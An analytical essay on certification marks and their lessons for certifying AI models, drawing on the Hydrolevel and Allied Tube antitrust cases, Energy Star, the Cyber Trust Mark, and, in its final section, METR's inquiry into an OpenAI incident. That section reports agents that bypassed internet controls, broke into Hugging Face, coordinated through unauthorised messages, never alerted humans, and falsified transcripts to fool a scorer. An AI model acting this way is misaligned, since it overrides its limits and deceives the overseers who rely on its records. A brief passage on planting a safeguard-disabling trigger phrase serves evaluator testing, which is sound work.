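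General-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, follow a separate route without a notified body. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice also asks these developers to use independent evaluators in many cases. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An employer could therefore buy a CE-marked hiring system that only its provider had assessed, built on a model that no outside body had certified.

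## Hydrolevel and Allied Tube: rivals shut out through safety standards

PIP's certifier approved a bad product, but in two American cases established manufacturers used a safety standard to keep a rival's product off the market. Both rivals sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, which forbids companies to conspire against competition. They won in the Supreme Court, but only many years after losing the sales.

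### A letter about boilers

The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned the low-water fuel cutoff, a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel before the water drops low enough to risk an explosion. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body with over 90,000 members, required one in its boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. Volunteers from industry did much of the work of writing and interpreting ASME's codes.

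McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for decades with a fuel cutoff that used a float. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling one that used a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, which would sometimes have made the probe cut off the fuel when the level was safe, so Hydrolevel built in a short time delay. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an M&M customer for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

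John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an insurance executive. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded the question to get the answer no. M&M sent the letter under another executive's name. ASME's staff passed all such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a question he had helped to write. He treated his answer as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery on 29 April 1971.

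Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The appeals court pointed out that this did not follow, because a manufacturer could place the cutoff high enough to allow for the delay. The code required only that the fuel be off by the time the water reached a certain level. But M&M's salesmen used Hardin's statement to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

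Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. In June 1972 ASME wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of Hardin's answer and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. In 1974, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Hydrolevel's difficulties, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had all acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the original question, which became known only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within a few months.

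In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James because he was good at getting the bodies that wrote codes to "legislate" for the company's products. The executive cited M&M's market share of more than 70% as evidence of James's success.

### Why ASME had to pay

M&M and Hardin's employer, both owned by the same conglomerate by then, settled for $725,000 and $75,000 respectively. ASME went to trial and lost, and the judge ordered it to pay more than $7 million. An appeals court found that sum excessive, and ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

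ASME argued that it was not responsible because it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court ruled against ASME six to three. Five of the six justices in the majority relied on apparent authority, the doctrine that an organisation is liable for people who appear to outsiders to be speaking for it. Hardin's answer had hurt Hydrolevel only because customers thought it came from ASME.

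The majority also reasoned that making ASME liable for everything its volunteers did in its name would give it reason to supervise them, which only ASME could do systematically. If it were liable only for conduct it had approved, it could protect itself by knowing as little as possible about them. Its non-profit status made no difference, since the codes brought it fees, prestige and influence.

Justice Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had exposed the society to a ruinous bill, and it might stop answering questions altogether. ASME had found a better response. It had begun to publish the written questions it received along with its answers, and its reviews had already found a few answers that needed technical corrections. An AI certifier will get similar questions, such as whether a new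 kind of filter counts as a safeguard. It could also publish its answers, with the names and employers of the people who drafted them. If ASME had done this in 1971, Hydrolevel would have learned about Hardin's part that year.

### Packing a vote

James and Hardin worked in secret, but the steel companies in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) did not need to, because they broke none of the standards body's rules.

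The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with little or no change. Underwriters Laboratories normally would not certify an electrical product that fell outside the Code, and many insurers would not cover a building that did not conform to it. In 1980 nearly all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was steel. Indian Head began to offer plastic conduit, which it said was cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. It asked the association to approve plastic conduit in the next edition of the Code. One serious worry, which had some scientific basis, was that the plastic might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

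One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people, including the wife of one of Allied's sales directors, and spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, ruling that Allied had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

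A jury found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which the law would triple. The trial judge overturned the verdict under a doctrine called *Noerr* immunity, which allows companies to jointly petition the government for a law that hurts their competitors, even by deceptive publicity. Allied argued that it had done much the same thing, since governments routinely copied the Code and lacked the expertise to second-guess it.

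The Supreme Court acknowledged that the argument had some merit but rejected it by seven votes to two. No government had given the association any official authority, and many of the people who voted on its standards stood to gain from restricting competition. Allied had also organised the votes that decided the matter, rather than only trying to persuade an independent body. It remained free to lobby legislators or present accurate evidence about fumes to the association.

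The award covered only the sales that Indian Head lost because customers avoided a product outside the Code. Indian Head had not sought damages for harm from governments' adoption of the Code. Companies that persuade a government to restrict trade are generally immune from antitrust liability, so an AI developer would probably find it harder to recover its losses if a state made a biased safety standard compulsory than if customers adopted it voluntarily.

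### What the courts require, and how long they take

These decisions still allow competitors to sit on a standards committee. But the U.S. Supreme Court expects safety standards to rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments", and to be set through procedures that stop members with a financial interest from biasing the standards. A body cannot excuse its members' conduct by pointing to rules that lack such protections. An AI standard-setter should therefore not let a developer's employee interpret a rule that affects a rival, or give someone a vote on the requirements just because they pay a membership fee.

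Courts can also accept standards that hurt some companies for good reasons. Most lower courts weighed a standard's harm to competition against its benefits, and the U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Hydrolevel* that nobody in that case was challenging a good-faith interpretation reasonably based on safety. A certifier that refuses a dangerous model and records its reasons should therefore be fairly safe from antitrust liability.

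The remedy is slow. Hydrolevel waited eleven years from Hardin's letter to the Supreme Court's ruling, and before the trial it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. Indian Head waited about eight years. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 Code and for all buildings in 1987, before the courts had finished with the case. A start-up whose AI model could not get a mark would probably run out of money or replace the model long before a court ruled.

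The prospect of triple damages may still deter some companies. A 2004 statute exempts standards bodies from the tripling if they have notified the antitrust agencies of their work, but the exemption does not cover the companies that take part.

### Standards that can stretch

James and Allied's recruits had to manipulate a standards body from within. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer, 2017) explains that the owner of a certification mark may be able to exclude a company far more easily. American law forbids the owner to refuse a product that meets its standard, but the owner can keep the standard vague or change it. Fromer gives three examples.

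The first is Jezebel, a fashionable kosher restaurant in New York that sought certification from the Orthodox Union in 2012. The Union found nothing wrong with the food but objected to the name, that of a wicked queen in the Bible. The owners renamed the restaurant JSoho to get the certificate. It closed within a year, although it had also changed chefs and had mixed reviews. According to the registration of the Union's mark, its rabbis have supervised the goods and services, so the Union can decide what they look for. Yet the Union explained on its website that its symbol on packaged food concerned only the food, not what was printed on the label.

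Film ratings are even vaguer. The Motion Picture Association of America, whose members were the six major Hollywood studios, gave the independent film *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer* an X for its "disturbing" moral tone. Respectable cinemas would not show X-rated films. The producer sued, claiming that equally violent films had received the milder R rating. Fromer cites research by David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson that supports the general complaint. They compared the association's ratings with those of a website that scores films for parents and takes no money from producers. Among films with middling scores, those from the major studios were 24.2% less likely to get an R than independent ones. After they accounted for independent producers' taste for controversial material, a 7.1% gap remained.

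The makers of *South Park* described a subtler kind of favouritism. When their independent film *Orgazmo* received the most restrictive rating, the ratings board told them that it did not advise producers on how to get a better one. When their later film for a major studio received the same rating, the board gave them a detailed list of what to cut. An AI certifier could apply the same standard to everyone and still favour a large developer by telling it exactly which answers failed, while telling a start-up only that its model had failed.

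The standard for Swiss watches, by contrast, was precise, but its owner could change it. Swiss parts had to make up at least 50% of the value of a watch's movement until, after pressure from watchmakers in Switzerland, the minimum rose to 60%. The larger firms said others were gaming the old rule, for example by assembling a watch abroad and putting in the last screw in Switzerland. Smaller firms, which relied on cheaper foreign parts, thought the larger ones wanted to weaken them. The American registration describes the watches only as Swiss in origin, which fits either percentage.

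Fromer does not conclude that any of these certifiers acted in bad faith. Diners may want a kosher restaurant to have a respectable name, and buyers may want a Swiss watch to have more Swiss content. But outsiders cannot tell whether the certifiers acted in good faith, because certifiers do not have to explain their decisions.

### Fromer's remedies

Fromer would not have the government write the standards. Federal officials took over a decade to issue detailed rules for organic food, and critics soon complained that the rules were out of date. Safety tests for AI models would age much faster. She proposes instead that the government protect a certification mark only if its owner follows fair procedures:

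- The owner would publish its test in far more detail, and the trademark office would check that it was clear.
- Companies and consumers could comment on a new standard and on any later change. The trademark office might presume that a change was harmful unless the owner gave a plausible reason for it.
- The owner would publish its decisions, with reasons, so that a rejected applicant could compare its treatment with others'.
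- Applicants could appeal, and the people who judged them would have no conflict of interest.
- Government officials would audit a random sample of decisions.

Under Fromer's proposals, an owner that used its standard to exclude companies unfairly could lose its registration, and the antitrust agencies would watch certifiers that dominate their markets. Fromer accepts that some of these measures might cost more than they are worth.

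An AI certifier should not publish its whole test, because developers could train their models on the questions. But Fromer does not ask every certifier for the same amount of detail. Certifiers that rely on judgement could disclose less about the test in advance and explain more afterwards. An AI certifier could publish the hazards it tests for and the results it requires, keep the questions secret, and give every rejected developer an equally full explanation of why its model failed.

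### Why a certifier may need some protection from rivals

An excluded company could also turn to a competing certifier, and regulators could make it easier for new certifiers to start up. Barnett, in *Intermediaries Revisited* (2012), warns that easier entry may make certificates less reliable. A certifier needs years to earn a reputation and must often work at or below cost until it has one. It will make that investment only if it expects good profits later, and the risk of losing those profits then gives it a reason to be careful. If new rivals can easily compete the profits away, it has less reason to be honest.

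But Barnett does not think protected certifiers are reliably honest either. Buyers and sellers who depend on an established certificate find it costly to switch, so they put up with some bad work. After the Enron scandal of 2001 destroyed the auditor Arthur Andersen, no new firm joined the small group that audits large American companies. No significant competitor entered the bond-rating market in the years after the financial crisis, either. A dominant certifier can therefore save money by testing a little less carefully, as long as its users stay.

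To illustrate both effects, suppose a certifier can save $200,000 by skipping part of an evaluation, with a 5% chance of being caught. It expects to be in business for another ten years.

| Market | Future profits | Share it loses if caught | Expected loss | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few certifiers, and buyers can switch | $10 million | All | $500,000 | Testing properly |
| Many certifiers | $3 million | All | $150,000 | Skipping tests |
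| Few certifiers, and buyers are stuck | $10 million | One fifth | $100,000 | Skipping tests |

The certifier tests properly only if it has a lot to lose and its users can leave. Barnett's partial remedy is to make certifiers non-profits or similar bodies, whose managers gain less from cutting corners. Fromer replies that non-profits also want revenue and may favour the clients who supply it. The Orthodox Union, for example, gets 90% of its funding from kosher certification. TRUSTe began skipping its yearly reviews while it was still a non-profit, which supports her doubts.

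Barnett is mainly worried about certifiers that are too lenient, and Fromer about certifiers that exclude applicants. Their proposals conflict less than they seem to, because limiting the number of certifiers doesn't require limiting the number of developers that qualify. But when there are fewer certifiers, a wrongful refusal does more harm, since the developer has fewer other places to apply. A market with two or three AI certifiers might produce more careful evaluations, but it would have a much greater need than a market with twenty for the published reasons and independent appeals that Fromer recommends.

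### Rules that could favour large AI developers

A rule can keep developers out even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. Testing costs are the simplest example. A $500,000 evaluation would take 0.01% of a large developer's $5 billion revenue, but 10% of a start-up's $5 million revenue. The test may still be no more thorough than necessary, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

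The certifier could charge developers by size, as certifiers commonly do. But if five large developers pay $2 million each and twenty start-ups pay $50,000 each, the large developers supply about 91% of the certifier's income, and it will hesitate to offend them. Grants or a common fund for small applicants would reduce this dependence, as would shorter tests for models that are clearly less capable, whoever makes them. According to Fromer, the British government reviews certifiers' fees to make sure they do not price out qualified businesses.

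Evaluators also need access that the public does not have, but some access requirements can shut out rivals. If every applicant must hand over its model's weights, a company that builds on another developer's hosted model cannot apply, because it does not have them. A certifier could let the supplier provide the weights directly, or accept the supplier's own certificate for that part of the product. If neither would be enough to evaluate the product's safety, refusing the mark is fair.

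Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raise the hardest problem. Their developers cannot recall every copy or force users to install a fix, and other people can train away a model's refusals. If the standard requires a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no open-weight developer can meet it. Such a rule would benefit large developers that sell access to hosted models, but it would also address a real hazard, as the steel companies' objection to plastic conduit did.

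The history of plastic conduit suggests a narrower rule. The most serious worry was about fires in high-rise buildings, and the association began by allowing plastic in low ones. A certifier could similarly distinguish between open-weight models by removing each model's safeguards, as a skilled attacker would, and testing what it can do. If the model still cannot give serious help with, say, building a biological weapon, the inability to recall it matters much less, and it could qualify. If it can, the certifier should refuse the mark, even though this helps the model's hosted competitors.

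| Rule | Fair safety requirement | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An expensive test | The hazard calls for it, and models that do not pose the hazard can skip it | Every applicant must take it, though a cheaper test would find the same faults |
| Access to weights or internal records | The evaluator needs them to answer a stated question and accepts equally good evidence | The certifier insists on a form of access that only large developers can give |
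| Limits on open weights | The model is dangerous once someone removes its safeguards | The certifier refuses all open-weight models, whatever they can do |

The motives behind a rule are a poor guide to whether it protects safety or shuts out rivals. The jury in *Allied Tube* found that the steel companies acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but also that they had subverted the process and could have expressed their opposition in less restrictive ways. More useful tests are whether there is evidence of the hazard, whether a narrower rule would deal with it, and whether established developers must meet an equally strict rule for the hazards of their own products. For instance, a standard would look suspicious if it barred open weights because nobody can recall them but let a developer that hosts its model change it without telling the certifier.

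A rule can also reduce the risk by requiring a result and leaving the method open. ASME's code required the fuel to be off before the water fell too low, and let manufacturers decide how. In his letter, Hardin turned that requirement into an objection to one design. Like ASME's code, an AI standard could require a model to resist a certain level of attack without specifying the type of filter, so that a start-up with an unfamiliar method could still prove that it works.

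When the evidence is inconclusive, a certifier could refuse the mark for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and publish what further evidence would change its decision. Full approval of plastic conduit took seven years, and few AI start-ups could survive a delay that long.

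## Energy Star and the US Cyber Trust Mark: marks owned by a government

TRUSTe depended on fees from the websites it judged, and ASME let volunteers from industry interpret its boiler code. A government that owns a mark can fund it from taxes and prosecute people who lie to get it. The United States has tried government ownership with Energy Star, a label for energy-efficient products introduced in 1992, and the Cyber Trust Mark, a newer label for the security of internet-connected devices.

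### The petrol-powered alarm clock

By 2009 Energy Star covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. The label was valuable to them because federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried it or met a similar federal standard, and many labelled products qualified for tax credits or state rebates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy (DOE) ran the programme together. For most products, they took the manufacturer's word for how much energy the product used.

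The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether a dishonest company could get the Energy Star label. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake manufacturers, using little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. They applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

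One of the certified products was a petrol-powered clock radio called Black Gold, which was the size of a small generator and was described in the application as "surprisingly quiet". The online system flagged only unusual efficiency figures, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description. Energy Star also approved an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. When GAO claimed that its dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the list, an official asked whether the figure was right and accepted GAO's confirmation by email.

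Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected a fan because the trade body named on the application had never tested it, and a light bulb because it had no certificate from an approved laboratory. But they were less careful with the air cleaner, which needed to meet a UL safety standard. GAO left the space for UL's file number blank and later said by email that the product met the standard, and nobody checked with UL.

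GAO did not test the programme's checks on products already on sale. Those checks relied on tests of high-volume products and on companies reporting their competitors, which sometimes worked. After rivals complained about LG's refrigerators, DOE eventually ordered LG to take the label off some of them, and LG went to court over the testing methods. Most manufacturers presumably did not invent their figures, so GAO's success with 15 products does not mean that three-quarters of real labels were false.

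Energy Star's failure suggests that fees are not the only cause of lax certification, because an agency with thousands of applicants and few staff has its own reasons to skip checks. Congress paid for the programme, so the agencies had no need to please the fake companies. But EPA had automated its online applications to save administrative costs, and it said that limited resources kept it from testing more products on the market.

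An AI certifier could copy GAO's method and test its evaluators by sending them a model with a planted fault, such as a phrase that switches off the safeguards, to see whether they find it. This would be easiest with small models, which could plausibly come from an invented company. Nobody could convincingly invent a frontier developer, so for larger models the certifier would need a real one to cooperate.

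### Independent tests that manufacturers pay for

Since 2011, every Energy Star product has needed third-party certification based on tests in an EPA-recognised laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* reports more than twenty certification bodies and over 500 laboratories. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* says that manufacturers could still use their own unaccredited laboratories under a witnessed or supervised testing programme.

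The certification bodies also test products already on the market. Early in the reform, EPA set the annual sample at no less than 10% of the distinct models, according to *ENERGY STAR Testing and Verification*. The certification bodies must pick at least half of the sample at random. The rest can include models that sell well, that have failed before or that a competitor has questioned. Manufacturers pay for these tests. DOE pays for a smaller set of its own, aimed at products it has reason to doubt.

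In 2023 the certification bodies tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, which EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports as a compliance rate of 94%. The overall rate hides a large difference between lighting and everything else:

| Products | Models tested in 2023 | Models disqualified in 2023 | Disqualified as a share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, light fittings and decorative lights | 132 | 45 | 34% |
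| Everything else | 1,086 | 29 | 3% |

These shares are rough, because some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year and the sample includes suspect products by design. EPA had already put some bulb makers under closer supervision. At the end of 2024 it retired the label for most lamps and light fittings, because lighting in general had become so efficient.

The low failure rate outside lighting suggests that the new system works reasonably well, although there is no comparable figure from before 2011. But the system keeps some of the ties that caused problems in Gujarat. The certification bodies that approve products also test them after sale, so a failed test can expose their own mistake. For refrigerators, dishwashers and several other appliances, the manufacturers' trade association, AHAM, administers verification. DOE's separate tests matter because they don't depend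 on the manufacturers' money or the certifiers' goodwill.

Testing a sample of 10% of models a year also suits appliances better than AI. If models were chosen entirely at random, a refrigerator model sold for three years would have about a 27% chance of being tested. An AI model replaced after six months would have about a 5% chance. An AI certifier would have to test a much larger share of models, or test each one soon after release.

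### Congress rescues Energy Star

In 2025 EPA staff heard at an internal meeting that the agency would eliminate Energy Star, according to a New York Times report cited in Scientific American's *Shuttering of EPA’s Energy Star Program Would Affect Electric Bills*. The president's budget included no money for EPA to run the program. The administration argued that the label was a "government-sponsored advertising regime" because it does not stop anyone from buying or selling anything, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration seeks to eliminate or privatize the Energy Star program* (2025).

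Like any voluntary mark, Energy Star advertises the products that carry it, and taxpayers cover part of the cost. But buyers benefit too. EPA estimated that the programme saved participants $42 billion on utility bills in 2020, more than a thousand times what the government spent on it that year.

Congress kept Energy Star going by requiring EPA to spend at least $33 million on it in the 2026 fiscal year, in a bill the president signed on 23 January 2026, Facilities Dive reported. The House passed the budget package by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* from The Public's Radio, though members were voting on much more than Energy Star. An association of building owners gave some of the credit to Senator Susan Collins, who had requested GAO's covert test.

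Less than six weeks later, EPA agreed to hand the programme to DOE. EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) is meant to last ten years, but it is not binding, and either agency can leave with 365 days' notice. Under a plan released in August, DOE will take over the trademark and all operations by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026).

The move makes some sense because DOE already writes the test procedures and enforces the mandatory efficiency standards for many of the same products (Beveridge & Diamond, *DOE Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*). The law firm still found the timing unusual, because Congress had just made sure that the money went to EPA. In June 2026 a House committee proposed about $33 million for the following year, again through EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as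 DOE Transition Begins*. Some supporters are optimistic, including one cited in Freedman's *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (2026), who thinks DOE's success with a similar partnership, the Better Buildings Initiative, shows that it can run Energy Star.

The programme has survived but is weaker. EPA's funding for it fell from $44.2 million in 2015 to $32.1 million in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Many of its longtime staff left in 2025 through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs, a supporter told Utility Dive. According to the transition plan, EPA has not worked on updating the efficiency requirements since early 2025.

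Such a pause would probably do little harm to an appliance label for a while. EPA typically reviews the requirements for a product once half of those sold carry the label, because a label on nearly everything no longer helps buyers choose. A pause would do more harm to an AI safety mark, because attackers would keep finding new ways around safeguards while developers kept earning the mark by passing old tests.

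### The Cyber Trust Mark loses its lead administrator

In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for a voluntary label on consumer wireless devices. Each label would have a QR code linking to information such as how long the manufacturer promises to provide security support. The FCC owns the mark, but private organisations called cybersecurity label administrators will certify the products. One of them, the lead administrator, also recommends standards and tests, plans publicity and deals with the FCC on behalf of the others.

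In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, the company behind the UL mark, as lead administrator and conditionally approved 11 label administrators. The following month a new administration took office, and Brendan Carr became the FCC's chairman.

News broke in June 2025 that Carr had ordered an inquiry into UL and other administrators over possible ties to China, including testing sites there. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* explains that a 2017 Chinese law requires domestic companies to assist state intelligence, so Beijing might be able to force a firm with operations in China to hand over data. The concern is reasonable, because a lab that tests a home camera may discover a weakness before the manufacturer has fixed it.

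Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, disputed the case against UL. She said that UL had laboratories around the world and that the FCC could require it to test only outside China. That would have dealt with most of the worry about laboratories, but Beijing could still have pressured UL through its other business in China. Neuberger also argued that UL was the fastest way to get secure devices into people's homes, because consumers trusted it and its laboratories could start immediately. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr’s Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC ‘Internet Of Things’ (IOT) Device* (2025) criticized the case against UL much more angrily.

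One label administrator, CTIA Certification, withdrew in August 2025. UL gave up the lead role on 19 December, writing that it had delivered many of the role's "foundational elements" and mentioning unspecified "other considerations". Nextgov/FCW could not establish whether the inquiry influenced the decision. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 15-Business Day Filing Window* (2026), which invited new applicants, gave no reason for UL's withdrawal. The inquiry may well have led UL to leave, but neither UL nor the FCC has said so.

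The FCC took applications for the lead role from 7 to 28 January 2026. On 13 April it chose the ioXt Alliance, which was already a conditionally approved label administrator. The FCC (2026) said in its announcement that under Carr it had pursued the programme "with a greater emphasis on national security".

### ioXt's ties to industry

The FCC describes ioXt as an independent American non-profit. But ioXt Alliance (2026) says it has "a broad coalition of leading technology companies and industry stakeholders". An organisation can be independent of any one manufacturer and still depend on the industry as a whole. Neither ioXt nor the FCC named the companies in their announcements or said how much of ioXt's income comes from them, so a buyer could not tell from the announcements whether device makers fund the body that recommends their tests.

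The lead role creates another conflict because ioXt, as a label administrator, may certify products in competition with the organisations it coordinates. It could recommend tests that suit its own laboratories or clients. The FCC says in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) that it retains "ultimate control" of the programme and will put UL's earlier recommendations out for public comment. It also requires ioXt to submit an annual audited statement of what it spends on the programme and what it receives from the other administrators. That statement would not show who pays for ioXt's other work.

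No federal agency will pay ioXt for running the programme. The label administrators must share its costs and will presumably recover them from the manufacturers whose products they certify. The organisations making the certification decisions therefore need that revenue, although the FCC does not.

### No certified products yet

No product appears to carry the Cyber Trust Mark as of early December 2026. Administrators may not certify anything until they are accredited specifically for this programme. In January 2026, the FCC had not yet defined the scope of that accreditation (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window*, 2026). In late October, Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge of the rollout, still hoped labelled products would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers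 within a year*, 2026).

Basic rules are also still undecided. The FCC proposed in October that manufacturers renew each certificate every three years, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The agency is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed to children. The public has until 23 December to comment.

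That will be 33 months after the FCC adopted the framework. The dispute over UL explains only part of the delay, because FCC staff were still reviewing UL's proposed standards four months after UL left.

### What changes when a government owns the mark

A government's power to punish is useful, but much of it does not come from owning the mark. In January 2010, Haier agreed to repair certain freezers in customers' homes for free after DOE investigated whether they used more energy than Haier had reported. DOE obtained that agreement partly by enforcing compulsory efficiency standards, which also covered freezers without the label. A private AI mark could benefit from a regulator with similar powers.

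Lying to the government is also a crime, and officials told GAO that this deterred false applications. The threat of prosecution will not deter much if nobody checks the figures, and GAO found that the warning about it appeared on only some of the forms and cited the wrong part of the U.S. Code.

Public ownership also brings outside scrutiny. GAO and the two agencies' inspectors general repeatedly criticised Energy Star's controls, and the agencies could not replace them with friendlier auditors. TRUSTe, a private certifier, skipped reviews for years before the Federal Trade Commission brought its case. A private AI certifier could invite similar inspections, but it would have to give the inspectors funding and access that it could not withdraw after a bad report.

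The same features that would strengthen a government's AI mark could also cause new problems:

| What the government brings | How it could help an AI mark | How it could harm one |
|---|---|---|
| Tax money | The owner need not please the largest developers | A budget cut stops the owner from updating its tests |
| Power to punish | A developer that hides a failed test risks prosecution | Officials can put pressure on a developer over an unrelated dispute |
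| Purchasing | Agencies that must buy certified models create demand | A developer that is wrongly refused loses those customers too |
| Security expertise | Officials can share secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | Officials can exclude foreign models or evaluators without publishing evidence |

National security would be especially hard to handle fairly. A government might have good grounds to refuse its mark to a Chinese model or an evaluator with offices in Beijing, and to keep its evidence secret. It could also give the same explanation when its real aim was to protect American developers from a cheaper rival. Fromer's remedy of publishing reasons for each decision would not work well when the evidence is secret, but a judge or inspector with security clearance could review the evidence instead.

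A government that vouches for a model also risks embarrassment if the model later causes serious harm, so it may be slow to withdraw the mark and admit a mistake. It could avoid this problem by approving evaluators without endorsing any model, as California has chosen to do.

Both American marks ran into trouble after the change of government in 2025, but Energy Star was better protected because Congress had written it into law in 2005 and millions of people had bought labelled products. The Cyber Trust Mark was based on a commission's rules and had no certified products, so few manufacturers or shoppers had much to lose if it stalled. A government-owned AI mark would be similarly vulnerable in its first years, and an election could easily come before anyone relied on it.

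## METR's inquiry at OpenAI: what an evaluator of frontier models can vouch for

An AI mark can certify only what its evaluators can find out, whether a government or a private body owns it. How much they can find out depends largely on the developer, which controls the model and the records of what it did. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers examine a serious incident at the company, and their published report describes the terms of their work in unusual detail.

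### What METR was asked

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a command line. Without instructions from a human, some agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were running with reduced safeguards, and the model that drove most of the attack was for internal research only, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

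On 29 July METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, agreed with OpenAI to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the seven questions they had to answer:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
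- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. A certifier would need answers to most of these questions before giving a model a safety mark.

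OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents began leaving one another unauthorised messages in May and had taken control of part of its research systems by 19 July. METR's report therefore covers only the middle of the episode.

### What METR saw and found

OpenAI first shared about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. By the end of the first visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts and a copy of the message board the agents had used. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the researchers could not tell how much they were missing.

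They checked by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time they found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages.

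TÜV's auditors could have made a similar comparison between PIP's gel purchases and its output of implants. METR's check was weaker in one respect, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records, but it made a real difference to the findings. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

They still could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. But they could ask for more data, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

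Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, although all the false records the researchers found were small trials of the technique. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer they expected to grade them, and the researchers found little sign that they were trying to hide from people.

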